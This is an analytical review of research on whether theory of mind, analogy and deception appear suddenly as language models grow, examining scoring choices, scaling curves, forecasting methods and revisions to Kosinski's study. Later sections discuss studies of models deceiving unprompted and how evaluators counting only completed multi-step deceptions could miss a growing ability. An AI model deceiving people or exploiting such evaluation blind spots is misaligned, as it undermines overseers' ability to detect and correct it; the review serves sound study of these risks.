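The reply makes a good case that counting was a large part of GPT-4's difficulty. It gives weaker support to the original claim about GPT-3, which the researchers did not retest. The code also converted the letters into numbers, turning an unfamiliar problem into a more familiar one. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that people solve problems that way too.

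Other evidence suggests the counting explanation is incomplete. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT models could generally name the next or previous letter in an invented alphabet, so they could do at least the simplest lookup. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) gave children, adults and language models letter-string problems in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols. The children and adults easily transferred what they knew to the unfamiliar symbols, but the models did not.

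De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated three of the original study's four kinds of test with an open model, Mixtral-8x7B. They confirmed the reported effects for the digit matrices and the stories, but Mixtral did not beat people on letter strings. The matrix results are therefore not limited to davinci-003. However, Webb and colleagues had put their matrices online before Mixtral's release in December 2023, so the argument that the format was new to the model is weaker for Mixtral than for GPT-3.

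## How many models, sizes and test items does such a claim need?

The GPT-3 models that Kosinski tested have an estimated 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The three smallest solved none of his tasks, and every model that solved any has either 175 billion parameters or an undisclosed number. The change from solving none to solving some therefore spans a 26-fold increase in size, and he tested no model of known size in between.

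### What a gap in sizes can hide

Suppose a model with 1.3 billion parameters gets 25% of prompts wrong, each tenfold increase in size halves this error rate, and errors are independent. The table shows how often models of different sizes would answer all 16 prompts correctly in one of Kosinski's tasks.

| Parameters | Error per prompt | All 16 prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 25% | 1% |
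| 6.7 billion | 15% | 7% |
| 20 billion | 11% | 16% |
| 60 billion | 8% | 27% |
| 175 billion | 6% | 39% |

A researcher who tests only the models with 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters sees scores of 1%, 7% and 39%, and may well conclude that the ability appeared above 6.7 billion. Adding models with 20 and 60 billion parameters would split the last rise into steps of 9, 11 and 12 points, with the number of parameters roughly tripling at each step. The curve would still bend upwards because of the 16-prompt rule, but the error rate falls at the same pace throughout.

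A real threshold could just as easily lie in the gap. If the error rate stayed at 15% up to 100 billion parameters and then dropped to 6%, the three models would still produce the same scores. To locate a threshold between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters to within a factor of two, a researcher would need four more model sizes, for example 13, 25, 47 and 91 billion.

Models closer in size have closer scores, so it takes more test items to tell them apart. On 40 tasks, the 20-billion-parameter model in the example would solve about 6 and the 60-billion-parameter model about 11. The smaller model would do at least as well by luck about one time in eight. A test would need about 200 tasks, or 3,200 prompts, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

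Scoring each answer separately makes a difference between models easier to detect with the same prompts. On Kosinski's 640 prompts, the two models would differ by 1.9 standard errors when scored by single answers, but by only 1.2 when scored by solved tasks. Both figures assume independent errors, so a test whose stories share a template would need even more items.

### The same size with different training

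In Kosinski's tests, davinci-002 scored 5% and davinci-003 scored 20%, though the two models are estimated to be the same size. If that estimate is right, the improvement came from training, which for davinci-003 included fine-tuning on human ratings.

The biggest gain in the study came with GPT-4. OpenAI has not disclosed that model's size, so nobody can plot the gain against parameter count. Even the GPT-3 sizes are outsiders' estimates. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* also used estimates, from the research group EleutherAI, because OpenAI did not publish the sizes of the models it sold.

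Release date, training data, fine-tuning and size tend to change together in commercial models. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* describes a further problem it calls "training away". Companies can keep updating a closed model on new test items, so its score improves even if it still produces answers in the same way. If researchers publish a test that one release fails, a later release may pass it simply because the test was published.

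### Two broader sets of tests

Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the largest LLaMA2 model, with 70 billion parameters, on five kinds of social reasoning. They also tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA2 but put those results in a supplement. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats.

All three models scored at or near 100% on false-belief questions, including those about newly written stories. A test that every model passes can't show how an ability grows with size. On Kosinski's stricter test, though, GPT-4 scored 55 points higher than GPT-3.5.

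The other tests ranked the models inconsistently. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, hints and remarks that characters do not mean literally, and LLaMA2 did worse than people on all three. The order reversed on the faux pas test. In one story, Lisa tells Jill that her curtains are horrible, without knowing that Jill has just bought them, and the models had to say whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. LLaMA2 did better than people on this test, GPT-4 did worse than people, and GPT-3.5 got almost every story wrong.

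The correct answer to this question is always no, so a model that tends to assume the character didn't know will score well without following the story. Strachan and colleagues concluded from follow-up tests that LLaMA2's advantage was illusory and may have come from this bias. GPT-4 usually replied that the story did not give enough information. When the researchers asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know, GPT-4's score rose from below human level to perfect.

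The 15 chats don't make up for a small set of stories, because repeating a test only shows how stable a model's answers are. Only new stories can show whether it would do as well elsewhere. Comparisons with people need the same care. The GPT models did poorly when Strachan and colleagues altered the false-belief stories, for example by making some containers transparent, but the 757 people who took the altered versions also failed on half of them.

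Jones, Trott and Bergen come closer to isolating the effect of model size in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* (2024). They gave theory-of-mind tests to four base versions of GPT-3 and to davinci-002, the only one of the five that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and Kosinski's estimates of the models' sizes.

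| Test | 350 million | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion | davinci-002 (175 billion) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 51 | 46 | 48 | 61 | 74 | 83 |
| Beliefs about beliefs | 63 | 62 | 63 | 65 | 73 | 84 |
| Explaining non-literal remarks | 19 | 31 | 48 | 75 | 83 | 86 |
| Indirect requests | 58 | 50 | 47 | 47 | 50 | 63 |
| "Some" and "all", version 1 | 17 | 32 | 43 | 50 | 25 | 59 |
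| "Some" and "all", version 2 | 45 | 42 | 47 | 49 | 45 | 73 |

Scores for explaining non-literal remarks rise in nearly a straight line when parameters are plotted on a logarithmic axis, with gains of 21, 24 and 19 points per tenfold increase. The raw gains of 12, 17 and 27 points seem to accelerate because the steps in size are unequal, at roughly 4-fold, 5-fold and 26-fold.

False-belief reasoning is the best candidate for an ability that appears at a threshold size. The three smaller models score at chance, and the largest scores 11 points above it. With 192 stories, the standard error near 50% is 3.6 points, so the largest model's lead over chance is probably real, although the stories come from only 12 scenarios. Between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, accuracy rises by about 9 points per tenfold increase in size, similar to the 8 points that Trott and colleagues found across 41 open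 models. With only one model above chance, we can't tell whether the improvement was sudden.

Davinci-002 scored another 13 points higher on false beliefs at the same estimated size. Its different training was associated with as large an improvement as 26 times more parameters. But it scored only half as high as the base model on the first test of "some" and "all". In that test, a speaker might say that some of three pizzas have cheese in the crust. A listener should conclude that not all of them do, but only if the speaker has checked all three. Jones and colleagues think the wording of this version may be ambiguous, since people also did badly on it.

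The remaining tests show little or no growth with size. In the test of indirect requests, a character might say it is cold, either knowing or not knowing that the heater is broken. Davinci-002 classified every remark as a request, so it scored exactly 50%. An accuracy score near chance can therefore come from giving the same answer every time, as well as from random guessing.

### False beliefs in open model families

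Researchers who use open models can look up the number of parameters and, for some families, the training data. Trott and colleagues used models from five families and found that size, amount of training text and instruction-tuning together accounted for 44% of the variation in accuracy. Only size had a clear effect of its own. Models from the same family also tended to give similar answers, so several models from one family provide less independent evidence than the same number from different families.

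An additional test covered seven larger or differently built models, including 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The best scored 73.4%, slightly below the 74.5% scored by OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters. A chart of all these models would therefore show scores generally rising with size, but large models from one family would often score below smaller ones from another.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models on the same stories and also found that larger models did better overall. But the two analyses assume different curves. Trott and colleagues' line rises by the same number of points each time the parameters multiply by ten. Kouwenhoven and colleagues' statistical model adds the same amount to the log-odds of a correct answer for each extra billion parameters, so going from 1 to 2 billion has the same effect as going from 31 to 32 billion. Neither study compares its curve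 with one that has a threshold.

The OLMo 2 family allows a cleaner comparison, and its average accuracy rose with size without a sudden jump. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also used a stricter score that gives credit only if a model is right with both "David thinks" and "David goes to get". By this score, the smaller models came to do better on true beliefs during training, and the larger ones on false beliefs.

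They tested 50 saved copies of each model, spaced evenly through the main phase of training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they also tested every available copy and found that scores varied considerably from one to the next. A study that tests only the final copy of each size may therefore test one model when its score is unusually high and another when its score is unusually low. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 80% on a grammar test within 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to score consistently above chance on the false-belief test.

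Rivière and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and three sizes of OLMo 2, from 1 to 13 billion. The largest models of the two families are almost the same size, but Pythia was trained on 299 billion tokens and OLMo 2 on 5 trillion. Averaged over training, both were right about 64% of the time when the character knew the truth, but Pythia was right only 34% of the time and OLMo 2 49% when the character held a false belief.

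These two models have nearly the same number of parameters, but only OLMo 2 ended training above chance. The amount of training text may not fully explain this, because the families also differ in design and data. Some researchers look for thresholds in pretraining loss (the loss in the main phase of training) instead of parameter count, because it reflects both model size and the amount of text.

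### Analogy and deception

How much analogy scores improve with model size depends heavily on what other abilities the test requires. In Haj Ahmed and Grissom's test of proverbs, Gemma 3 improved much less with size in Amharic than in Arabic. The researchers suggest that weak Amharic held the models back more than any limit on their reasoning. If so, a threshold in the Amharic scores would reflect when a model learns the language more than when it learns to draw analogies.

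The length of the test items matters too. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) describes a test of 340 pairs of analogous stories. Larger models did better on it, but their advantage shrank as the stories got longer. In Minegishi and colleagues' small networks, the ability to combine learned relations improved steadily with size, but the ability to draw analogies did not.

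Some older analogy tests are now largely too easy for the newest models. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five leading models letter-string problems in a scrambled alphabet, with 1,200 problems for each model and setting. GPT-5.4 solved 99.17% at one spacing between letters and 97.33% at the other. GPT-4 had solved 21.7% of the scrambled problems in Webb and colleagues' 2025 study.

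That is clear progress, and 1,200 problems are enough to measure small differences. But the five models come from different makers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. GPT-5.4's accuracy also changed with its reasoning-effort setting, which affects how much it reasons before answering. A study of size would need to hold that setting constant, or test every model at several settings.

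Evidence on deception is thinner. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) measured deception in response to harmless prompts and found that larger open models tended to deceive less. Size accounted for only about a third of the variation in its two deception scores. Updates within a series had no consistent effect. Deception was lower in Qwen3 than in Qwen2.5 but higher in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o.

These scores measure how much models deceive when nobody asks them to, so they can't show at what size a model becomes able to deceive. The most useful comparison of that ability across model sizes is still Chern and colleagues' test of three Llama 2 models in the burglar scenes, which used only two templates.

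### What a study of thresholds would have to report

To support a claim that one of these abilities appears at a threshold in scale, a study would need:

- **One model family.** The models should share a design, training data and fine-tuning, so that size is the main difference. OLMo 2 comes close, but even there the 13-billion model saw about a quarter more text than the two smaller ones.
- **Many sizes.** They should be closely spaced around the supposed threshold. Testing several neighbouring training checkpoints of each model would show how much its score varies by chance.
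- **A continuous score beside the strict one.** Both should come from the same answers. For false beliefs, this could be the change in the probability of each location when the character misses the move.
- **Enough items.** The test has to distinguish neighbouring sizes, with enough different scenarios that one familiar plot can't decide the result. It also needs controls that expose fixed answers, and a range of difficulty that avoids scores of 0 or 100% for every model.
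- **A forecast made in advance.** Researchers should use the small models to predict the large ones' scores, with a margin of error, and publish the prediction before testing them.

The forecast is necessary because emergence in the threshold sense is partly a claim about prediction. Trott and colleagues' figure of 8 points per tenfold increase describes models they had already tested. No published study of theory of mind, analogy or deception appears to have made such a forecast.

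Kouwenhoven and colleagues' results allow a rough test after the fact. The table shows the score predicted for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by a straight line through the scores of the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models, with model size on a logarithmic scale.

| Stories | Forecast for 13 billion | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, "David thinks" | 65% | 94% |
| True belief, "David thinks" | 67% | 19% |
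| Average of all four kinds | 59% | 64% |

The forecast for the average is off by only 5 points, but the other two are off by 29 and 48. A line through two data points gives a crude forecast, and each kind of story has only 48 examples. Still, a 48-point miss is too large to attribute to sampling error, and it concerns a skill the larger model seems to have lost.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also computed the probability of each location for every story. Repeating the forecast with those probabilities would show whether the preference for the wrong location grew gradually between 1 and 13 billion parameters or did not appear at all in the smaller models.

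## Does the measurement argument itself hold up?

Most critics of the measurement argument accept that some jumps disappear under a different score, but they disagree with Schaeffer and colleagues about what follows. Some defend the strict scores, and others report sudden changes that remain under continuous scores. Even a sound reply to the measurement argument may not support the claims about theory of mind, analogy or deception, because those claims rest on different models and tests.

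### When an almost correct answer is worthless

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei defends exact-match scoring with an arithmetic example. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. Wei accepts that 37 is closer than −2.591, but sees no use in giving it partial credit and considers any rule for doing so arbitrary.

Berti and colleagues make a related complaint that token edit distance doesn't reflect how far off an answer is numerically. If the correct sum is 9724 and a model writes 2724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. If the correct answer is 10000, a model that writes 9999 is off by only one but has no digit right.

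The computer scientist Boaz Barak compares such tests to a hurdle in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). As an athlete trains, the height she can jump rises steadily, but her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Barak agrees that many sudden gains in language models disappear under a smoother score. But many real tasks require a long series of correct steps, and one mistake can ruin the rest, so he doesn't conclude that all emergence is a mirage. Often nobody knows how to divide such a task into steps until someone has solved it, so there is no smoother score to track before then.

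Schaeffer and colleagues can accept all of this. They use edit distance to measure how a model's outputs change as it gets larger, not how useful the answers are. The athlete does become able to clear the hurdle within a short period, but her legs don't change suddenly.

This reply justifies a strict scoring rule for Kosinski's results, but it doesn't make the jump more informative, because his models may still have been improving steadily on single prompts. The reply doesn't apply to Hagendorff's burglar scenes, which need only one choice each.

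### A smooth curve found afterwards

Wei says that a smoother score would be very valuable if it could forecast the strict one. Wei and colleagues found early improvements in loss in 2022, but could not predict from them when the ordinary scores would start to rise. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar point, telling Quanta Magazine that the 2023 paper does not explain which scores will jump or when, so in that sense the abilities are "still unpredictable."

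A common answer is that any curve would look continuous if researchers tested enough model sizes, since nobody expects a model with 1,000,001 parameters to do far better than one with 1,000,000. Wei replies that a continuous curve can still be flat up to some size, and that researchers can't predict the rise from the flat part. He notes that researchers have predicted GPT-4's loss on some tests from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, but that other behaviours can't be predicted even from models trained with half as much.

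Berti and colleagues question how smooth the GPT-3 curves were. When Schaeffer and colleagues enlarged their arithmetic tests, they plotted accuracy on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as a rise from 0.1% to 1%. On answers of three to five digits, accuracy rose from below 10% to nearly 100% as the models approached their largest size. A logarithmic plot is sensible for checking whether small models occasionally succeed, but it makes this final rise look more gradual than it was.

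They also find the 2023 search for jumps in BIG-Bench too strict, because it counted a case only if its emergence score was above 100. A model family with results of 5, 10, 20 and 90% would score 8.5, so the search would not count it.

Hu and colleagues forecast a programming score almost exactly, which is the best counterexample to Wei's claim that emergent abilities cannot be predicted from smaller models. However, their largest model was small, and their method does not work for multiple-choice tests.

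In 2024, Schaeffer, Miranda, Koyejo and six other researchers studied multiple-choice questions. They tested five model families on twelve sets of questions and followed the score through each stage of its calculation. The first stage was the log probability of the right answer among everything the model could have written next. The second was the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options, and the third was whether it was the most probable option. At each stage, they measured how closely the score on each question tracked the amount of computation used in training.

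On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. That fell to about 40% once the researchers compared the right answer with the other options. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

The wrong options cause the trouble because their probabilities also change as models grow. Suppose that in a larger model the probability of the right answer rises from 2% to 4%, and that of the only other option rises from 1% to 6%. The right answer is now twice as probable, but its share of the two options' combined probability has fallen from 67% to 40%, so the model picks the wrong option. These shifts do not cancel out when researchers average over many questions.

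The Brier score did not solve this problem, although the 2023 paper used it to make LaMDA's jumps disappear and described the resulting curves as "smooth, continuous, predictable". A continuous score can therefore remove a visible jump without making the result easier to forecast. The false-belief tests have the same problem because they also compare two answers. Between 7 and 13 billion parameters, OLMo 2 began to rate the wrong location as more likely than the right one in many true-belief stories, and a forecast based only on the right location's probability might have missed this.

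This reply reopens the question of whether the abilities were unpredictable, which is one half of the threshold claim, but does not settle it. The psychologists never tried to forecast their results from smaller models, so the lack of a successful forecast is not evidence that one was impossible.

### Forecasting from fine-tuned small models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast when an ability would appear using only models that did not yet have it. They worked with OpenLLaMA, an open family with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and measured each saved copy's progress by its pretraining loss, L. They described the score on a test as

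score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here B is roughly the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A is how fast it rises after that. The formula describes a flat line with a bend in it, and the aim is to predict E.

When the researchers fine-tuned models on examples of the task, the bend moved to a higher loss, so weaker models began to succeed. More examples moved it further. They fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the bend for models without fine-tuning.

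They fitted the curve to the 3-billion-parameter model alone and checked it against the two larger ones. The four tests covered exam questions (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), common sense (CommonsenseQA) and grammar (CoLA). All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss. A loss 0.1 lower means the model gives the correct next token about 10% more probability on average.

The forecasts worked only over a short range. The researchers could predict success in models trained with about four times as much computation as those used to make the forecasts on the exam and mathematics tests, and about twice as much on the other two tests. They contrast this with the thousandfold range OpenAI had reported for abilities that had already started to improve.

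The larger models' results were also available from the start, so these were forecasts of known outcomes. The researchers predicted only one unknown outcome, on a hard programming test. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems, and the researchers expected progress to begin at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this prediction because Llama 2 has no model that large.

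Researchers could apply the method to false beliefs, but fine-tuning might teach a small model a shortcut, such as always answering as if the character is wrong. The training examples, like the test, would need true-belief controls.

### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Snell and colleagues measured progress by loss partly because of earlier work by Du and colleagues. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

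On eight of the tests, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematics problems in the two languages, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores rose gradually.

The threshold can be converted into a model size. If the amount of training text is fixed, the loss follows

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and N₀ and α are constants. Setting L(N) equal to a threshold η gives

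N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Models smaller than this stay at chance. Training on more text lowers the loss further, so a smaller model can cross the same threshold. This would explain why an ability can appear at different sizes in different model families.

To test whether scoring caused the flat stretch, Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions using the probability of the right answer. That probability also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier, but only to 0.75, the score of a model that always gives all four options equal probability. A model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5 on these tests. The equal-probability model scores better because it is better calibrated, even though neither model has learned anything about the questions.

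Du and colleagues then calculated the Brier score that guessing would give on each of the four tasks in the 2023 paper's LaMDA figure, and found that only the largest LaMDA model did better. The smooth curves may therefore show smaller models becoming less confident in wrong answers. This reading depends on an assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores, but it weakens what had been some of the best evidence for the measurement argument.

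Other researchers have found similar patterns. Snell and colleagues saw flat stretches in performance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they used a probability score. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), small models of several sizes learned to recall and resume an earlier sequence. In one setting, all of them acquired one part of this skill at a loss of about 0.065, although the larger ones needed fewer training examples. In another setting, the smallest model acquired it at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest.

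Berti and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. If the biographies were too small a share of the mixture, a model memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Model size also had a threshold, and both thresholds remained when the researchers used a continuous loss.

These results are the best evidence that scoring does not explain every flat stretch. But they support a narrower claim than sudden emergence, because Du and colleagues found a bend followed by a gradual climb. They used continuous scores only for the exam questions, so the thresholds in mathematics still depend on exact-match scoring. The value of 2.2 also applies only to their training text and way of splitting it into tokens. Loss is also an imperfect guide to ability, since the survey by Berti and colleagues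 mentions two models with matching losses and very different abilities.

False-belief performance in Pythia and OLMo 2 depended on both model size and the amount of training text, which is consistent with a loss threshold for theory of mind. Nobody appears to have tested for such a threshold by plotting a continuous false-belief score against loss. Outsiders can't do this for the commercial models that Kosinski, Webb and Hagendorff tested, because they have neither the losses nor the copies saved during training.

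### Models that differ only by chance

Researchers usually train one model at each size, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from luck. A random seed sets a model's starting parameters and the order in which it sees its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models that differed only in this seed.

In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful models grew gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

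The table shows how this works with made-up numbers. A model that has learned the task gets 95% right, and one that has not gets 50% by guessing.

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of models that learn the task | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Average accuracy | 54.5% | 63.5% | 72.5% | 81.5% | 90.5% |
| One possible series of single models | 50% | 50% | 50% | 95% | 95% |
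| Another possible series | 50% | 95% | 50% | 95% | 95% |

Average accuracy rises by nine points at each step. A researcher with one model per size would see a single clean jump 57% of the time, and the size at which it appeared would depend on luck. In most other cases, the scores would rise and then fall at least once.

When Zhao and colleagues rescored the sums by the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, the models still formed two groups, so strict scoring did not create the groups. They also found a real minimum size. No model learned to handle longer sums with fewer than three layers when the researchers varied the number of layers, or with fewer than two attention heads per layer when they varied the number of heads. Most models began to succeed only at larger sizes.

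Training hundreds of large language models would be too expensive, so the researchers took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 500 million parameters and reset its last attention layer and its output layer in 80 different ways. They trained each version on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some versions scored close to 0% on MMLU and others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. With the same mixture, a version three times larger always scored about 25% or higher.

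A score of 0% on four-option questions means the model did not answer in the required format. This experiment is therefore better evidence about learning to take the test than about the knowledge the test is supposed to measure.

In such cases, average performance improves smoothly with model size, as Schaeffer and colleagues argue, although single models can improve suddenly, as their critics argue. Berti and colleagues summarise a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang that is consistent with this. It covered two sets of models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp jump with size on any of twelve tests. But Sun and Wang fitted smooth curves to large mixed groups of models, so sudden improvements in individual models could have averaged out.

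Random variation between training runs makes a jump in a psychological ability more likely to be a real difference between models, but less likely to be an effect of size. The false-belief studies used one training run for each size of OLMo 2, so the 50-point fall in true-belief accuracy between 7 and 13 billion parameters could be specific to those two runs. Training the same models again might move the fall or remove it. Pythia has ten runs for each of its smaller sizes, but Pythia models stayed at chance on these stories, so comparing their runs would not help.

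### A mechanism that forms suddenly

Those Pythia runs are useful for studying simpler abilities. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani and colleagues used ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one task, the input is a sequence ending in 8 and 9, followed by the same sequence up to the 8, and the model has to predict the 9.

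The probability of the right answer stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of training, those copies are 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7% of the total steps. The timing of the rise varied between runs. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

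The researchers then examined what had changed inside the network. Before the jump, the relevant attention heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterwards, one head attended to the previous token, and another attended to the part of the first sequence that the model needed to copy. Together, the two heads let the model find what had followed the 8 the first time.

To check that these patterns caused the improvement, they took a head's attention pattern from the copy that could do the task and applied it to the same head in the copy just before it. They did this for each head in turn, then transferred the patterns of the most influential heads together. Changing up to 16 heads this way gave the earlier copy most of the missing performance, although its other parameters stayed the same.

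A second experiment suggests that learning takes so long because the model must first find which parts of the input matter. The researchers trained a small transformer on strings of 16 binary digits, where each digit of the answer depended on three digits of the input. The model made no progress for long periods and then improved in steps. When the researchers pushed its attention towards the correct digits from the start, it learned smoothly and almost immediately.

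Even here, how sudden the change looks depends on what researchers measure. In Barak's own experiment on a similar problem, the error and the loss fell abruptly while the network's weights on the relevant digits grew more gradually. A continuous score of the outputs can therefore fail to show progress inside the network. But Baherwani and colleagues produced the ability by changing a mechanism, and changing the score could not have done that.

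The same experiment might work for false beliefs. Sahin and colleagues have identified attention heads that detect outdated information in one Qwen model, and saved copies of OLMo 2 exist from throughout its training. If heads from a late copy made an earlier copy answer questions about false-belief stories correctly, without making its answers about the true-belief versions worse, that would be much better evidence for a sudden change than any of the published score curves.

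### Do the abilities come from examples in the prompt?

Lu and colleagues (2024) question whether emergent abilities are separate abilities. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested four model families, including GPT-3 and LLaMA, on 22 tasks. Without solved examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a memory test with questions about Hinduism and a grammar test with nonsense words.

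Lu and colleagues concluded that many apparently new reasoning abilities were one general skill, learning from examples in the prompt. They thought fine-tuning on instructions improved scores without adding real reasoning.

The burglar scenes and Kosinski's stories contained no solved examples, so the explanation does not apply to them directly. But GPT-4 and the later GPT-3 models had been fine-tuned, which may have given them something like solved examples in advance. OLMo 2 provides clearer evidence because its largest model averaged well above chance on the wine stories before any instruction fine-tuning, although it got most of the true-belief stories with "thinks" wrong.

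Berti and colleagues doubt that the conclusion still holds for newer systems such as OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on graduate-level science questions. High scores alone do not refute the conclusion, because developers also train these models extensively to solve problems. However, the scores make results from GPT-3 and other models of its time a poor guide to current models.

### When an ability appears, and whether it exists

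The measurement argument is about when and how abruptly an ability appears, not whether a particular model has it. The largest GPT-3 model's multiplication score is the same whether or not the smaller models' scores rose smoothly toward it. Likewise, GPT-4 would still have solved the same 30 false-belief tasks if performance had improved smoothly across models.

A jump in scores can't establish that an ability exists either. OLMo 2's scores rose steeply on false-belief tasks worded with "thinks", largely because the model tended to answer as if characters were wrong.

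Berti and colleagues, following Krakauer and colleagues, would look inside the network instead. They ask whether a simple circuit tracks the ability, whether changing the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit can be used to predict the behaviour without considering every parameter. Researchers have not yet applied these tests to most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed. The experiments by Sahin and colleagues on false beliefs partly answer the first two questions for one model, but they do not show when the circuit formed.

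### Foreseeing deception

Schaeffer and colleagues write that sudden emergence matters for safety because, if it is real, larger models might "without warning, acquire undesired mastery over dangerous capabilities". Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported their findings under the unqualified headline *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023). Taken literally, the headline is reassuring, because developers could watch a dangerous ability grow and act in time.

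They could do so only if they were already measuring the right thing. Suppose a deception requires ten steps, such as keeping a false story consistent through ten questions, and one slip exposes it. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time would succeed in 3% of attempts. At 90% per step it would succeed in 35%, and at 97% in 74%. Someone who tested single steps would notice the danger early, while someone who counted only completed deceptions might see almost nothing until a model was quite good at it. As Barak points out, it is often unclear in advance what the steps are.

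Snell and colleagues name deception among the abilities policymakers would need time to prepare for. Their method could predict an ability's emergence only in models trained with up to about four times the computation of the model used for the forecast. Google's PaLM models went from 62 to 540 billion parameters in one step. If both were trained on the same amount of text, the larger one took almost nine times the computation, so a forecast from the smaller model would not have covered it.

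Training runs also vary randomly, so a safe result from one may not hold for the next. A safety test would have to cover the model a company releases, and preferably several copies saved during its training.

An ability can also appear without further training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance jumped once users told models to work step by step. The same instruction greatly improved GPT-4's answers in one of the burglar scenes, so a developer who had tested only the plain prompt would have underestimated a model already in use.

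According to the report, researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. The measurement argument gives developers good reason to use continuous scores and larger tests, which may reveal a dangerous ability earlier, but it does not justify waiting for a smooth curve as the warning. GPT-4 could already handle the simple burglar scenes, so it is more useful to ask what a model like that does when it has a reason to deceive.

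## How did the wording change between preprint, journal and later citations?

Kosinski posted seven versions of his theory-of-mind study between February 2023 and November 2024. He dropped "emerged" from the title but kept it in the abstract. The last column of the table shows the age group he compared with davinci-003 in each version. The model itself was the same in all seven.

| Version | Title | Emergence in the abstract | Children compared with davinci-003 |
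|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models | The findings suggest that the ability "may have spontaneously emerged" | Nine-year-olds |
| March 2023 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Seven-year-olds |
| August 2023 | "May Have" becomes "Might Have" | The findings suggest "the intriguing possibility" that it did | Three-year-olds |
| February 2024 | Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks | Still "may have spontaneously emerged" | Below three-year-olds |
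| October 2024 (PNAS) | Unchanged | It "may have emerged as an unintended by-product", as one possible interpretation | None in the abstract |

The comparison age fell from nine to seven mostly because Kosinski changed how he matched scores to children's ages. In February he matched a score of 70% to seven-year-olds, but his March abstract matches the same score to six-year-olds, so the figures for children must have changed. The comparison with nine-year-olds was current for only about five weeks. The later drops came from harder tests.

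Kosinski summed up the revisions in a change log: "Performance dropped but the results and the conclusions remain the same." That is fair if the conclusion is only that a recent model can solve these tests. But in February 2023 the conclusion rested on davinci-002 and davinci-003, the better of which solved only 20% of the tasks in the final version. It now rests on GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, after Kosinski had posted his first results. If he had given the final tests only to the original models, the paper would have been much less striking.

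"Spontaneously" was a risky word because readers can take it to mean "suddenly". Kosinski seems to have meant that nobody planned the ability. He compared it with earlier skills that were not "engineered or anticipated by their creators", and he added in a later version, "We do not posit that ToM should emerge randomly in LLMs." His phrase in PNAS, "unintended by-product", expresses that meaning better.

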